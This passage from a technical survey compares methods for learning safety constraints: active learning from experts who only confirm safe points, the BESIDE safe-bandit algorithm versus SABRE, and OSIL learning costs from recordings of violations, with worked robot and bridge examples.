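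Labels can also let the controller use settings outside the growers' usual range. If the growers never go above 22 °C, collecting more of their logs will not establish whether 24 °C is safe, but an expert who knows the answer can settle it with one label.

### Experts who only confirm what is safe

Some experts recognise safe behaviour but cannot reliably identify unsafe behaviour. Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David (2026), in *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, study a learner that chooses which points to ask about. If a point is permitted, the expert confirms it with probability ω. Without a confirmation, the learner cannot tell whether the point is forbidden or the expert failed to recognise it as permitted.

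The learner makes up for the missing "unsafe" labels with unlabelled points. If the share of loads that are safe is known to be 60 per cent, the learner can discard every rule that permits noticeably more. Any remaining rule that permits some unsafe loads must forbid about as many safe ones, and the expert's confirmations of safe loads will contradict that rule.

With a known share of permitted points, the number of questions is at most of the order of

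**(θ²/ω) · ln(1/ε) · (V ln θ + ln ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)).**

This is θ/ω times the classical bound for an expert who answers every question. For the bridge, with θ = 2 and an expert who confirms half the safe loads, the factor is 4. The extra θ appears because as few as one in 4θ of the points in the region of disagreement may be permitted, so most questions may go unanswered. Whether a better method could avoid this extra θ is an open question. If the share π of permitted points is unknown, the learner must ask additional questions, whose number grows like θ/(π²ω), up to logarithms, and does not depend on ε.

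The algorithm may return a rule that permits some forbidden points. When π is known, a planner can avoid these by acting only at points that all the remaining rules permit. The real rule is among them with probability at least 1 − δ, and when the algorithm stops, they disagree on at most a share ε of points. The theory requires a continuous distribution, so it does not cover the courier floor. Asking again does not help if the expert says nothing about a cell the robot often needs.

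### Measuring options instead of asking about them

Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, study a learner that tries options and gets noisy measurements of each one's reward and safety. In their linear bandit problem, each option has a list of known features, and its reward and safety values are sums of those features with unknown weights. Each safety measurement estimates how far an option is from the safety limit, which also helps the learner predict the safety of options it has not tried.

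The BESIDE algorithm looks for the best safe option. Its sample bound has one term for establishing which options are safe and another for establishing which are worse than the best safe one. To reject an option, BESIDE only has to show one of the two: that it is unsafe or that it is worse than the best safe option. Suppose route 1 is clearly safe and has a high reward. Route 2's reward is only 0.01 lower than route 1's, but it exceeds the safety limit by 0.5. Route 3 exceeds the limit by only 0.01, but its reward is 0.5 lower than route 1's. Detecting a difference of size g takes on the order of 1/g² measurements, which is 10,000 for a difference of 0.01 and 4 for a difference of 0.5. BESIDE can therefore reject route 2 as unsafe and route 3 for its low reward, without measuring either 0.01 difference precisely.

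BESIDE's guarantee is weaker than SABRE's. BESIDE may try unsafe options while learning, and with probability at least 1 − δ the option it returns exceeds the limit by no more than ε. That may be acceptable for an advertising budget, one of the uses Camilleri and colleagues have in mind, but not when trying an unsafe option means stepping on a rotten floor.

### Learning from recordings of bad behaviour

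Sometimes no expert is available to answer questions, but recordings of violations already exist, such as footage of drivers running red lights. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns from a small set of these "non-preferred" trajectories and a large set of recordings that earn high reward but vary in safety. The recordings have no labels for individual steps.

OSIL trains a cost model to give non-preferred trajectories higher total costs than trajectories from the large set. It then trains a policy to imitate the large set while keeping the predicted cost low. On the courier floor, every recording of the shortcut passes through B2, C2 and D2, so the model needs recordings of safe walks through B2 and D2 to attribute the high cost to C2. SABRE would need a single label to identify C2 as unsafe.

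Burnwal and colleagues' only theorem gives a lower bound on the policy's reward, based on how far the policy departs from the one that produced the large set. They do not prove how many recordings make the policy safe. In six simulated tasks, OSIL kept costs close to those of a method trained with the true costs and rewards. In one navigation task, they varied the number of non-preferred trajectories from 5 to 50. OSIL performed gradually worse with fewer trajectories, but still did better than the other methods tested.

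They attribute the decline to poorer coverage of bad behaviour. If violations came in ten equally common kinds, five recordings would leave a 59 per cent chance that the next violation was of a kind not yet recorded, and fifty would leave 0.5 per cent. SABRE treats whatever the expert has not settled as forbidden, so missing labels reduce its reward. OSIL has no such rule, and a danger missing from its recordings may also be missing from its learned costs.
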